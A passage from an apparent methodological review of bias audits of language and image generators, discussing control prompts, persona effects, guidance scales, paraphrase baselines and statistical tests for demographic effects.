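Ren and colleagues explain the earlier null result by noting that a share of 2.5% can hardly fall, but that is only part of the explanation. On the log-odds scale, which has no floor, the cautious sentence lowers Mistral's average share by only about 0.26 from the full persona, compared with 2.65 from the shortened one, presumably because it mostly repeats what the full persona already says. Risk-seeking still had a large effect with the shortened persona, between 36 and 75 points, so that finding holds with the new control. Ren and colleagues did not rerun the eight provider-hosted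 models, whose scores are still relative to the cautious persona.

The no-information reference avoids this fault, but it isn't neutral, because Ren and colleagues note that models under it already prefer some options to others. It also gives different results from a persona that contains no information. In one condition, they told five models that the user belonged to a group with an arbitrary code, "ZIV-4", which had no behavioural meaning. Compared with the no-information reference, this raised the log-odds of bold choices by an average of 1.59 over 94 questions of taste, enough to turn an even split into 83% bold choices. Describing the user as risk-seeking raised the log-odds by 9.06, about six times as much. The ZIV-4 prompt did mention risk and style, in order to say that the code was unrelated to them, and those words alone may have caused the shift.

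A second code shifted answers in the opposite direction. For three provider-hosted models, Ren and colleagues defined an invented trait as a preference for options with short names that appear early in a list. The trait should have had no bearing on taste, but it moved the answers by 0.80 towards the plain end of a scale from −1 (plainest) to 1 (boldest). Ren and colleagues had set the limit for "no effect" at 0.10.

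Ren and colleagues found that telling a model to apply a trait only where it was relevant, and otherwise to assume ordinary, understated preferences, kept unrelated choices stable in most tasks. They attribute this to the fact that the instruction specified which option to pick. A generic persona prompt such as "Act like an average person" may work the same way. If so, it would be a reasonable control for measuring how a nurse differs from a typical person, but it gives the model a definite character to play.

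An explicit statement of neutrality can also distort the effect under study. In 60 investment decisions, the prompt stated that the user had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. The models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one for a risk-seeking user and for a cautious one. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, the models chose it 95.0 percentage points more often for the risk-seeking user than for the cautious one. When the brochures were swapped, the difference was 69.5 points. Three of the five models accounted for this change, and the other two showed almost no effect.

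Two of the affected models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B, could correctly report at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference. Auditors therefore have to test whether a control is neutral by examining the model's choices, rather than by asking the model whether it understood the control as neutral.

### When the default is an assistant

Two earlier findings prompted much of the work on personas and bias. Deshpande and colleagues reported in 2023 that giving ChatGPT a persona can multiply the toxicity of its answers. Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with a persona openly reject stereotypes but make reasoning errors that reflect them. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) discuss both findings in *The Illusion of Debiasing* and ask whether a kinder persona would make a chatbot fairer. They tested three models with twelve personas, one high and one low for each of six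 personality traits, and compared each persona with the model's default, which has no trait description.

That default is far from unbiased. One of their tests uses questions that give too little information to answer, so the correct reply is always "unknown". Its score is

100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2S − 1)

where S is the share of errors that follow a stereotype. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly and always errs in the stereotyped direction scores 70. GPT-4o-mini scored 0 for race and gender by default, but 70 for physical appearance. Because the test has a correct answer, it measures the default's inherent bias directly. The personas mostly left the existing biases in place or made them worse.

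The comparison is harder to interpret for free text. Each persona prompt begins "Act as someone with the following characteristics", which the default lacks. For many traits, both the high and the low version made the model's writing more positive than the default. Opposite traits are unlikely to have the same effect on their own, so the cause may be something the two prompts share, such as the instruction to act as someone. A comparison with a generic persona that had the same opening would have tested this.

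Feng and colleagues mainly study the gap between groups, which is the average difference in how positively a model writes about them. A change in tone that affects every group equally doesn't alter the gap. Even on this measure, opposite personas often shift the result in the same direction from the default. GPT-4o-mini's gap between racial groups was 0.152 by default and smaller with eleven of the twelve personas. Its gap between religions was 0.076 by default and larger with at least eleven of the twelve. The high-honesty and low-honesty personas both narrowed the racial gap and widened the religious gap.

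Adopting any persona at all may have these effects. But all twelve comparisons for a given gap share one sample of default texts. If that sample had an unusually large or small gap by chance, every persona would appear to change the gap in the same direction. The 95% range for the default racial gap runs from 0.109 to 0.235, so chance is a real possibility. Most of the individual changes were not statistically significant, and Feng and colleagues rightly conclude that personas did not reliably make the models fairer. A second default sample would help show whether the few significant changes were due to the personas.

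A chatbot without a persona prompt also behaves like a particular character, an assistant that declines some questions a simulated person will answer. When Feng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a personality questionnaire with no persona, it refused 37 of the 1,500 items, and they had to discard five of the fifteen completed questionnaires. When they prompted it with the high version of a trait, it refused none.

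An invented example shows what this does to a comparison:

| Prompt | Answers that follow a stereotype |
|---|---|
| No persona | 2% |
| "Act like an average person" | 15% |
| "Act like a retired farmer" | 18% |

The farmer persona adds 16 points compared with no persona, but only 3 compared with the average person. The other 13 come from leaving the assistant's role, and any human character might have produced them. For a company deciding whether to give its chatbot a farmer's personality, the 16-point difference is the right figure, because its users would otherwise talk to the assistant. Feng and colleagues ask this kind of question, so their default is a suitable control. A claim about what the model associates with farmers has to be based on the 3-point difference or on a comparison with other occupations.

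Real models seem to show such a difference on some tests but not others. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, control personas scored about the same as no persona on questions about social bias, which a careful assistant and a careful person would answer the same way. Questions of taste have no such shared answer, and Ren and colleagues found that even a meaningless label changed the answers to them. An auditor who has run only one of the two controls shouldn't assume that the other would have given the same result, especially for opinions, preferences or free text.

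A comparison between two personas, like the one between professions in the Bark study, needs neither an empty prompt nor a generic persona as a control. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) change one attribute of a persona at a time and measure the difference in log-odds, for example between a user with high risk tolerance and one with low risk tolerance.

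Assistant training also affects these differences unevenly. Zhou and colleagues measured the effects of 57 attributes on three types of question, before and after the model OLMo-3 was trained on example responses. The training strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three types. A small gender difference in the trained model is therefore weak evidence of how large the difference was before training.

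## Observation of deployed systems given generic prompts

An auditor can also study a system's responses to generic prompts without comparing them with a second condition. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, did this with two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Each system produced 400 images for each of four phrases, 3,200 in all. The face-analysis program DeepFace then estimated the gender, race and age of the main face in each image, and its errors may affect the figures.

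| Phrase | GPT: women | Gemini: women | GPT: mean age | Gemini: mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% | 33.7 | 24.1 |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% | 32.9 | 25.3 |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% | 29.0 | 28.5 |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% | 31.7 | 26.5 |

The two systems lean towards opposite genders, so the average over both (61.5% women) describes neither. Within GPT, the share of women differs by almost 72 points between "a human being" and "someone". Kuan and Lee's ten nature sentences differed by at most 59 points on any one speech model, even though they had far less in common than these four phrases. Measured against equal shares, GPT leans towards men when the prompt is "a person" and towards women when it is "someone".

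The wording of the prompt clearly affects gender balance in Gemini as well as in GPT, although Balestri calls the effect in Gemini negligible. "A human being" gave 54 men in 400 images and "someone" gave two, so the odds of a woman rose from about 6 to 1 to 199 to 1. The difference looks small in percentage points because both shares of women are close to 100%. In log-odds it is 3.4, compared with 5.9 for GPT, though the 3.4 is imprecise because it depends on two images of men.

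The four phrases rank in the same order by share of men in GPT and Gemini, from "a human being" (most) to "someone" (fewest). Some neighbouring phrases are too close in Gemini to rank with confidence, but "a human being" and "an individual" produced clearly more men than the other two phrases in both systems. Balestri also stresses that the same phrase gives opposite results in the two systems, but for gender this is true only of the overall share of men. For age, the order of the phrases in one system is the exact reverse of the order in the other.

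Race varied much less. DeepFace classed 96.4% of the faces as White (96.9% for GPT and 95.9% for Gemini), and it classed none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black or Asian. Every prompt also contained the word "photorealistic", which Balestri added to avoid illustrations. Because all four phrases were paired with this word, it can't by itself explain the differences between them, but it may have influenced the overall proportions. These proportions also vary between image generators. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports that 10,000 images of "a photo of a person" from the openly available model Stable Diffusion XL were 47% White and 33% Black.

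### Who counts as "a person"

Linguists call a word marked if it carries an extra feature that its counterpart lacks. "Lioness" is marked because it can only mean a female, whereas "lion" can mean a male or any member of the species. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) traces the idea to Trubetzkoy's work on speech sounds and Jakobson's extension of it to meaning. Later writers applied it to social groups. If speakers mention race or gender mainly when someone differs from what they assume, the unmarked word "person" will often stand for a member of the dominant group.

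Wolfe and Caliskan looked for this pattern in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They used faces from FairFace, a dataset covering seven racial or ethnic groups, and checked whether "a photo of a person" scored higher than every caption naming a race. It did for 47.9% of White faces, but for no more than 5.0% of the faces in five of the other groups. When the other captions named a gender instead, the "person" caption scored highest for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women.

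These rates measure how often CLIP gives a face a particular caption, whereas an image generator starts from a caption and produces an image. By Bayes' rule, in a set with equal numbers of faces from all seven groups, at least 53% of the faces that CLIP would caption simply as "a person" would be White, although White faces make up a seventh of the set. A generator trained on captions with the same pattern could therefore draw mostly White people for "a person", even if its training images were balanced.

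Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) found a related pattern in CLIP with faces that changed from Black to White in steps of 5%. The score for the "Black" caption varied across the steps, while the scores for "White" and "person" stayed nearly constant and nearly equal.

*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) compared 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images of "a front-facing photo of a person" with images from more specific prompts, using a CLIP-based similarity score. The "person" images were closest to those of men (0.64), followed by women (0.59) and people of nonbinary gender (0.41), though the gap between men and women is small. They were also much closer to images of people from Europe (0.71) than to those of people from Africa (about 0.4). The scores measure resemblance, so they don't show how many of the 50 images depicted men.

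The newer systems in Balestri's study fit this account only in part. Gemini and GPT both draw nearly everyone as white, and GPT draws nearly every "human being" as a man. But Gemini draws a woman for "person" 99% of the time, and GPT usually draws a woman for "someone", which is as unmarked as "person". Markedness is a good reason to suspect that a generic word produces skewed images, but auditors have to measure the direction of the skew for each model and word.

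### Subtracting "a person"

An audit that uses "a person" as its control subtracts any skew in the outputs for that prompt. If GPT drew 97% of pharmacists as white, that share would hardly differ from the average for the generic phrases, so an auditor who published only the differences would report no racial bias. Readers can see the skew only if the auditor also compares the control with a reference standard.

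If the auditor wants to know what an added word does, the control should contain everything else in the prompt, including "person" and whatever bias that word carries. For example, "A photo of a person working as a nurse" and "A photo of a person" both contain "person", so its influence should largely cancel, at least in log-odds, and the difference between their results measures the effect of adding the occupation.

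However, the reply covers only cases where the auditor adds something to the prompt. An auditor who compares "a nurse" with "a person" has replaced one word with another, so the difference combines the effect of adding "nurse" with that of removing "person". Even with an addition, the ceiling on percentage points applies, so no occupation could raise Gemini's share of women more than one point above its share for "a person".

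### The empty prompt inside an image generator

Most openly available image generators are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image remains. In a common technique called classifier-free guidance, the model makes two predictions at every step, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, and combines them:

guided prediction = empty + w × (prompt − empty)

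The user or the software sets the guidance scale, w. At w = 0 the prompt has no influence, at w = 1 the model follows the prompt, and at higher values it exaggerates the difference between its predictions with the prompt and with an empty prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives default scales of 4.0 for FLUX.2 and 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3. The generator thus subtracts its own empty-prompt control at every step.

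A skew in the empty prompt therefore affects images for which the user did write a prompt. In an idealised case where the guidance responds to nothing in the image except gender, the log-odds L of a woman follow the same rule:

L(w) = L(empty) + w × [L(prompt) − L(empty)]

Suppose the empty prompt produces 60% women, and another prompt produces an even split with guidance at w = 1. For the second prompt, the share of women falls to 40% at w = 2 and 23% at w = 4. This happens because the prompt produces a smaller share of women at w = 1 than the empty prompt does, and stronger guidance magnifies that difference.

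Kim and colleagues found signs of this in real models. They generated images for 25 occupations, using four templates each, at low and high guidance scales. In the curves they fitted to the results, raising the scale did not change the share of women when it was about 61% for Stable Diffusion 3 or 63% for FLUX.2. Lower shares tended to fall and higher shares tended to rise. Under the guidance formula, the share stays the same only where the prompt matches the empty prompt, so they infer that the empty prompt leans female in both models. When they shifted the empty prompt's internal representation towards "male", the shares that stayed the same moved to 52% and 50%, which supports the inference.

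The lean also helps explain why, on FLUX.2, a higher scale strengthened the real-world majority gender in 96.2% of the combinations for male-majority occupations but only 39.6% for female-majority ones.

A more direct audit would set w to 0, generate images from the empty prompt alone and count the people in them. Many of those images might not show anyone. The closest available figure comes from *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which used 80 prompts about landscapes, food, animals and other subjects without people. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium put a visible person in 2.2% of the images. An empty prompt doesn't name another subject, so its rate could be much higher. At 2.2%, though, an auditor would need about 23,000 images to get 500 that show a person.

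Such an audit would also measure something slightly different from what guidance uses. When the model generates an image of a nurse, the empty-prompt prediction is made from a partly finished image of a nurse, and any skew in that prediction may not match the mix of people the model would generate from scratch with an empty prompt. The choice of empty prompt also complicates the audit, since Kim and colleagues use an empty string, a space or a padding token depending on the model.

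Uninformative text is no safer as a substitute. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that the commercial generator Midjourney can produce closely similar images for unrelated prompts that contain unknown terms. If an auditor's nonsense prompt led to one of these default images, the auditor would learn little more about the system's usual mix of people from 500 copies than from one.

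### Prompts that never mention gender or race

Ordinary descriptive words can shift the output as much as an occupation does. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for such words. A language model writes a prompt piece by piece, instructed not to reveal gender or race. Classifiers use the image generator's internal activity to estimate which group each candidate prompt would produce. The program keeps the candidates that lean most towards a chosen group while still reading like natural text.

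They tested the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on two versions that other researchers had modified to reduce bias. These are the shares of male faces:

| Source of the prompts | Original model | Debiased by retraining | Debiased during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model alone | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Search for male-leaning prompts | 91% | 76% | 67% |

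Plitsis and colleagues explain that the 53% in the first row averages over occupations with opposite stereotypes, which cancel out, so it doesn't show that the individual prompts are neutral. Single phrases also had large effects. On the original model, "artist" gave 58% men, and adding "focusing intently", which an auditor could easily have chosen as a harmless filler phrase, raised that to 79%.

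The search looks for extreme cases, so it shows that such prompts exist but not how often users write them. Some of the prompts also reveal more than the instructions allowed. Plitsis and colleagues removed prompts that revealed the gender, but one of their published examples still describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being", and another describes an engineer in a red dress.

The choice of denominator also matters here. For prompts about a person with an object, the language model alone produced 10% male and 0% female faces, presumably because most of the images had no face that the classifier could label. The search for male-leaning prompts raised these figures to 54% and 26%. The share of men rose by 44 points among all images but fell from 100% to about 68% among labelled faces. Much of the apparent shift towards men may therefore reflect an increase in images with visible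 people.

### One template judged against labour statistics

*Generating the Modal Worker* has no control condition either, and compares its results with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2023. It collected over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, using the one fixed template. The required format had separate fields for gender and ethnicity, so the models could not leave them out as they might in ordinary prose. The US figures suit the template because it asks for workers "in the United States". Balestri's "a person" names no country, so it has no equally obvious reference population.

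Averaged over occupations and models, the share of White workers was 31 points below the official figure and that of Black workers 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12 points above. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, which wasn't always that of the real majority. Women hold 23% of chefs' jobs, for example, but were the majority of chefs in all four models. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of those 27 the generated majority was women.

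Part of the racial gap may come from differences in labeling. The official categories overlap, so a cook can count as both White and Hispanic, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of profiles. A model that reproduced the workforce perfectly but gave each worker only one label would still appear to underrepresent some groups. The four average gaps add up to −11 points; they would add up to zero if both sources had put every worker in exactly one of the four groups.

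Whether women appear overrepresented or underrepresented depends on the method. Across occupations, they are modestly overrepresented on average. But in a regression that pools the models and gives less weight to unusual occupations, women are underrepresented by 6.1 points at the median occupation. In separate regressions for each model, they are overrepresented by 7 to 11 points in three models and underrepresented by 7.6 points in Gemini, so the pooled figure is a poor summary of the four.

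The regression partly serves as a control because it separates a shift common to all occupations from exaggerated differences between them. No single job title can explain a shift that appears across all 41 occupations. The shift could still come from the template, perhaps from its explicit request for an ethnicity. Running the template with "a person" in place of the occupation would have been a useful check. The study treats the labour statistics as a description of the workforce, not a target, because they reflect past inequality.

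### What a provider may add to the prompt

Balestri could observe only what went into each commercial system and what came out. The provider may run software in between that rewrites the prompt, adds instructions or rejects some images. An auditor who types "a person" therefore doesn't know whether the image model received those words or a longer description that a language model wrote from them.

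Suppose an image model draws women 20% of the time for any prompt that leaves gender open, and a hidden rewriter changes "a person" to "a woman" in 80% of requests. The user sees 84% women, the same result as from an image model that draws women 84% of the time without a rewriter. Subtracting the result for "a person" as a control doesn't remove the rewriter's effect. If the rewriter acts only on very short prompts and doesn't change "a person repairing a kitchen sink", the longer prompt gives 20% women. The auditor would measure a 64-point shift towards men and attribute it to the repair task, which had no effect.

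Balestri suggests that Gemini's preference for women may result from an overcorrection of male bias, and that GPT's preference for men may reflect less filtered web data. The audit did not test either explanation. The first fits the race figures badly. None of the 1,600 images had a face classed as Black or Asian, and a provider that had adjusted its system to show more varied people would presumably not have wanted that result. The same figures make it unlikely that either system was adding a range of ethnicities to these prompts at the time, though they don't rule out other kinds of rewriting.

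An auditor can run an openly available model directly and know exactly what text it receives. With a commercial system, the auditor would need the provider to disclose the final prompt. Without it, the measured shares still fairly describe what users get from the product, but the auditor can't tell from them which part of the product produced the skew.

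## Re-analysis of published audits with harmless rewording

Many bias audits take a complete text, such as a patient's case history, and change one detail, for example by making a male patient female. The flip rate is the share of cases in which this changes the model's answer. Language models also change their answers when someone rewords a sentence without altering its meaning, so a high flip rate may not be evidence of bias.

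Yang and colleagues, who regard every edit to a prompt as a compound treatment, measured both kinds of change. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and left out those in which the patient's gender matters clinically. In one version they swapped every gendered word. In another, the language model GPT-5.2 reworded a single sentence. Two models from DeepSeek's R1 family answered all the versions:

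| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by rewording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | about 7 questions |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | about 13 questions |

Chance can easily explain the difference between the smaller model's reactions to gender and to rewording (p = 0.27). The larger model reacted slightly more to gender than to rewording (p = 0.04). An auditor who saw only the gender column would have called the smaller model twice as biased as the larger one, although its excess over rewording is, if anything, smaller.

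A paraphrase baseline measures how much a model's answers change after an edit that shouldn't matter, whereas an empty prompt shows the model's default output. The paraphrase baseline therefore can't reveal an inherent bias. If a speech model voiced every manager as a man, however the prompt was worded, its flip rate under rewording would be zero.

A hospital would still have good reason to reject the smaller model, which changes 14.1% of its diagnoses, about one in seven, when somebody rewords a sentence. The baseline only suggests that the problem is general instability rather than a particular sensitivity to gender.

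### Building the baseline

The paraphrase must change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues count the tokens that the edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the length of the original. They then use GPT-5.2 to reword the original, allowing up to 50 attempts to match that share to within half a percentage point. If every attempt misses, they normally keep the one that came closest while changing less than the target. In one 58-token question about arms that ache after sneezing, the gender swap changes one token, and the matching paraphrase replaces "somewhat" with "fairly".

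Larger rewordings change the model's answers more often. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether patients could look after themselves at home, its flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens grew from 5% to 60%.

Their simpler control puts the same sentence before every text: "A family member came with me to the appointment." This leaves the patient's own words untouched, but it doesn't match the size of the edit, and another sentence might affect the model differently, as Kuan and Lee's nature sentences did. The sentence may also be relevant, since a patient with a relative at hand could find it easier to manage at home.

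*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes a control that more closely matches edits that change a name. It replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another name from its pool for Black women, and keeps the stated gender. Like the edit under study, this one changes the name, but it leaves the patient in the same demographic group.

### Measuring and testing the change

A flip rate registers a change only when the model's preferred answer changes. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares probabilities. Let P be the model's probabilities for the possible answers to the original text, Q those for the edited text, and M the average of the two. Then

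JSD(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) is the sum, over all answers k, of P(k) × log₂[P(k)/M(k)]. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same and the divergence is 0.021, while a drop from 52% to 48% flips the answer with a divergence of only 0.001.

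Each case yields two divergences, one for the edit under study and one for the paraphrase. A paired t-test subtracts the second from the first in every case and checks whether the average difference is above zero. The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues randomly resample the cases 1,000 times and count how often the edit's flip rate no longer exceeds the paraphrase's.

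Both tests ignore direction. To find out whether an edit pushes answers one way, they fit a regression:

Δ = β × d + error

Here Δ is the model's log-odds for the edited text minus its log-odds for the baseline text. For a gender swap, d is +1 if the edit turns a man into a woman and −1 if it does the reverse. A negative β means the female version lowers the log-odds of the answer being studied.

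### Gender and style in patients' messages

Yang and colleagues applied the unsigned tests to MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient texts. Its creators had reported that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Two Llama 3.1 models judged whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or needed resources such as lab tests. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added expressive language such as "really" and exclamations.

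The re-analysis included 120 tests, one for every combination of four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change. Five were significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests in a group, here 12. All five concern expressive language on the smaller model, and none was among the 60 gender tests. They are closer to two findings than five because they measure shifts on the same two questions in several ways.

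The paraphrases also matched the amount of change in these style edits less closely. GPT-5.2 came within half a point of the target for 98% of the gender edits, but for only 22% of the edits that changed more than a fifth of the text. All the paraphrases that missed the target changed the text too little, so those edits were compared with rewordings that were too small. This makes the null results more convincing and the five positive results less convincing, although half of the paraphrases for expressive language reached at least 97% of their target.

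The fixed sentence gave an even lower baseline. Compared with it, both kinds of style edit had significant effects, and expressive language affected the larger model too. The gender edits still had no significant effects.

Yang and colleagues also tried a baseline with no edit. They asked the same question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and checked whether an edit changed the answers more than repetition did. It did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Twelve of those 14 effects, including both gender effects, were not distinguishable from the effects of paraphrasing. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the change of test, as well as the change of baseline, may explain some of those twelve results.

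*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026), a study of stereotype statements, supports the idea that rewording adds variation beyond sampling noise. Eight language models answered each question three times. Their answers varied in 6.3% of cases when the wording was identical and in 10.5% when it changed, so more than half of the instability under rewording would have appeared without any rewording.

### Could the method detect a real effect?

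As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, 84 and 96 percentage points more than after harmless rewording. As a negative control, they kept the question but made the patient a year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). The larger model also showed little effect.

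The positive control is very easy to pass. It shows that the method can detect an excess of 84 points, but a worrying bias in treatment might be only five points. If a gender swap and a paraphrase each independently flip about 10 of 100 answers, the swap's excess would have to be roughly 11 points to pass the corrected threshold.

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the divergence reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. But the simulated edits randomly pushed some cases towards "yes" and others towards "no". The simulations did not test edits that push most cases the same way, as a bias against women would.

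The paraphrases may also change the meaning slightly. In a medical text, "fairly intense" could suggest a little more pain than "somewhat intense". If so, some of the change in output under rewording is a sensible response to new information, and the baseline against which the gender effect is compared is too high. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their null results as "indistinguishable from rewording", which is a weaker claim than "unbiased".

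### A steady shift can leave the flip rate unchanged

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show how poorly a flip rate reflects a consistent bias. They ran a clinical agent (a model that takes several decisions in sequence) ten times on unchanged cases. On average, two runs disagreed about 8.7% of the decisions, ranging from 2.2% for intensive care to 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs. They call this rate the instability floor. For a yes-or-no decision, they prove that

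expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + δ²

where δ is the change in the probability of "yes". A shift of 10 percentage points therefore adds only one point to the flip rate. If the auditor measures the floor on the original version alone, the effect can vanish entirely, as in this invented example:

| | Half of the cases | Other half | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for a male patient | 20% | 80% | 50% |
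| "Yes" for a female patient | 25% | 85% | 55% |
| Two runs with the male patient disagree | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| A male and a female run disagree | 35% | 29% | 32% |

Every woman is five percentage points more likely than the matching man to get a "yes", but the flip rate is the same as it would be if gender had no effect. Comparing the shares of "yes" answers (50% for men and 55% for women) shows the difference.

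Comparisons with paraphrases have the same weakness. If paraphrases raise the probability by 10 points in half of the cases and lower it by 10 points in the rest, their average effect is zero. They would still look more disruptive, by both flip rate and divergence, than a gender edit that adds 5 points in every case.

Yang and colleagues' study of biographies shows how a signed test can identify the direction of an effect. They took biographies of professors and nurses from Bias-in-Bios, a dataset for studying gender bias in job classification, and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. Changing the person described from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The decrease stayed between 0.47 and 0.57 across both models, both baselines and two separate sets of biographies, so there is little doubt about the direction of the effect.

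A shift of that size would lower an even chance to 38%. But the models' probabilities were usually much further from even, and their log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies. On the larger model, the share of answers changed by the gender swap was therefore only 0.7 percentage points higher than the share changed by rewording. The association is real and would matter in a close case, but it rarely decides whether these models call someone a professor.

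Yang and colleagues re-analysed DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions about people, without a signed test. They compared 14 profiles with a white man aged 60 in 70 scenarios. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 profiles differed significantly from the paraphrases on any of the five unsigned measures.

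This result doesn't rule out a consistent preference. All six race and gender profiles raised the log-odds on both models, although they share one reference profile, so they are not independent evidence. An average shift of 1.00 over 70 scenarios would differ significantly from zero, even after correction for 14 tests, if the shifts had a standard deviation below about 2.8. Yang and colleagues judged that their regression suits this benchmark less well because each profile is a separate category. But they had the log-odds for every version, so they could have tested directly whether the average shift from the profiles exceeded the average shift from the paraphrases.

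### Rewording can have a direction too

The choice of baseline still matters with a signed test. Yang and colleagues also repeated an older audit, Q-Pain, which uses 50 clinical cases to test whether models deny pain treatment more often to some groups. On GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant after correction, compared with 18 of 28 comparisons between a text and its paraphrase. These tests compare average probabilities of denial, so rewording had shifted the probabilities in a consistent direction.

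The effect on the race estimates is easy to see. The figures below give the change in the log-odds of treatment when the patient is not white:

| GPT-2 Large | Compared with fixed sentence | Compared with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Asian patient | −0.087 | −0.004 |
| Black patient | +0.034 | +0.117 |

Switching from the fixed sentence to the paraphrase raises both estimates by 0.083. Only the estimate of −0.087, from the fixed sentence, is significant, so an auditor would have reported a bias against Asian patients with the fixed sentence but not with the paraphrase.

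The biographies avoid this problem because half of the swaps turn men into women and half do the reverse. If the baseline shifts every answer towards "professor" by the same amount, the effects on Δ in the two halves cancel once the regression has applied the signs. In Q-Pain, all the race edits start from a white patient, so the shift does not cancel. Auditors should probably run edits in both directions when they can.

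Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, give another example of wording that shifts results in a particular direction. They studied which pronouns six language models use for people with particular physical features. Turning an open statement into a question, or mentioning gender, made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. If an auditor treated such changes as harmless, the baseline would include part of the effect being studied.

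### Putting a limit on what a null result can hide

An equivalence test is more informative than reporting that an audit found no difference. The auditor decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested the Q-Pain cases and six new ones on 24 configurations of 17 more recent models. They compared each patient with a white man in the same case and measured noise by rerunning the unchanged prompt. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. For pain ratings, 237 of 238 Q-Pain comparisons ruled out a difference of more than 0.25 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

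The evidence on opioids is weaker. Young and Matthews could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in their first study, which covered four models. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings.

### Does the design of the audit decide the verdict?

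Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, reported that the format of an audit can reverse its result. Language models favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests for charitable aid one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage.

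The audit consisted of 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applications in these requests differed only in the applicant's name, which suggested a race and a gender. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, or ranked it against three others.

The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half the advantage in *FairFund-Bench*. Extra data on hiring also ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one reported in *FairFund-Bench*. For lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

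As a positive control, they planted disparities of several sizes in the triage rankings, which is more informative than asking whether a patient is male. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They estimated a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error included zero, so the method is unreliable for effects that small.

The order of the candidates influenced the rankings, with the candidate listed first gaining 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049, but the difference between the two is within the margin of error. The evidence supports the claim that the order effect is "as large as any demographic effect", but not the abstract's stronger claim that verdicts reflect the audit's construction more than demographic bias.

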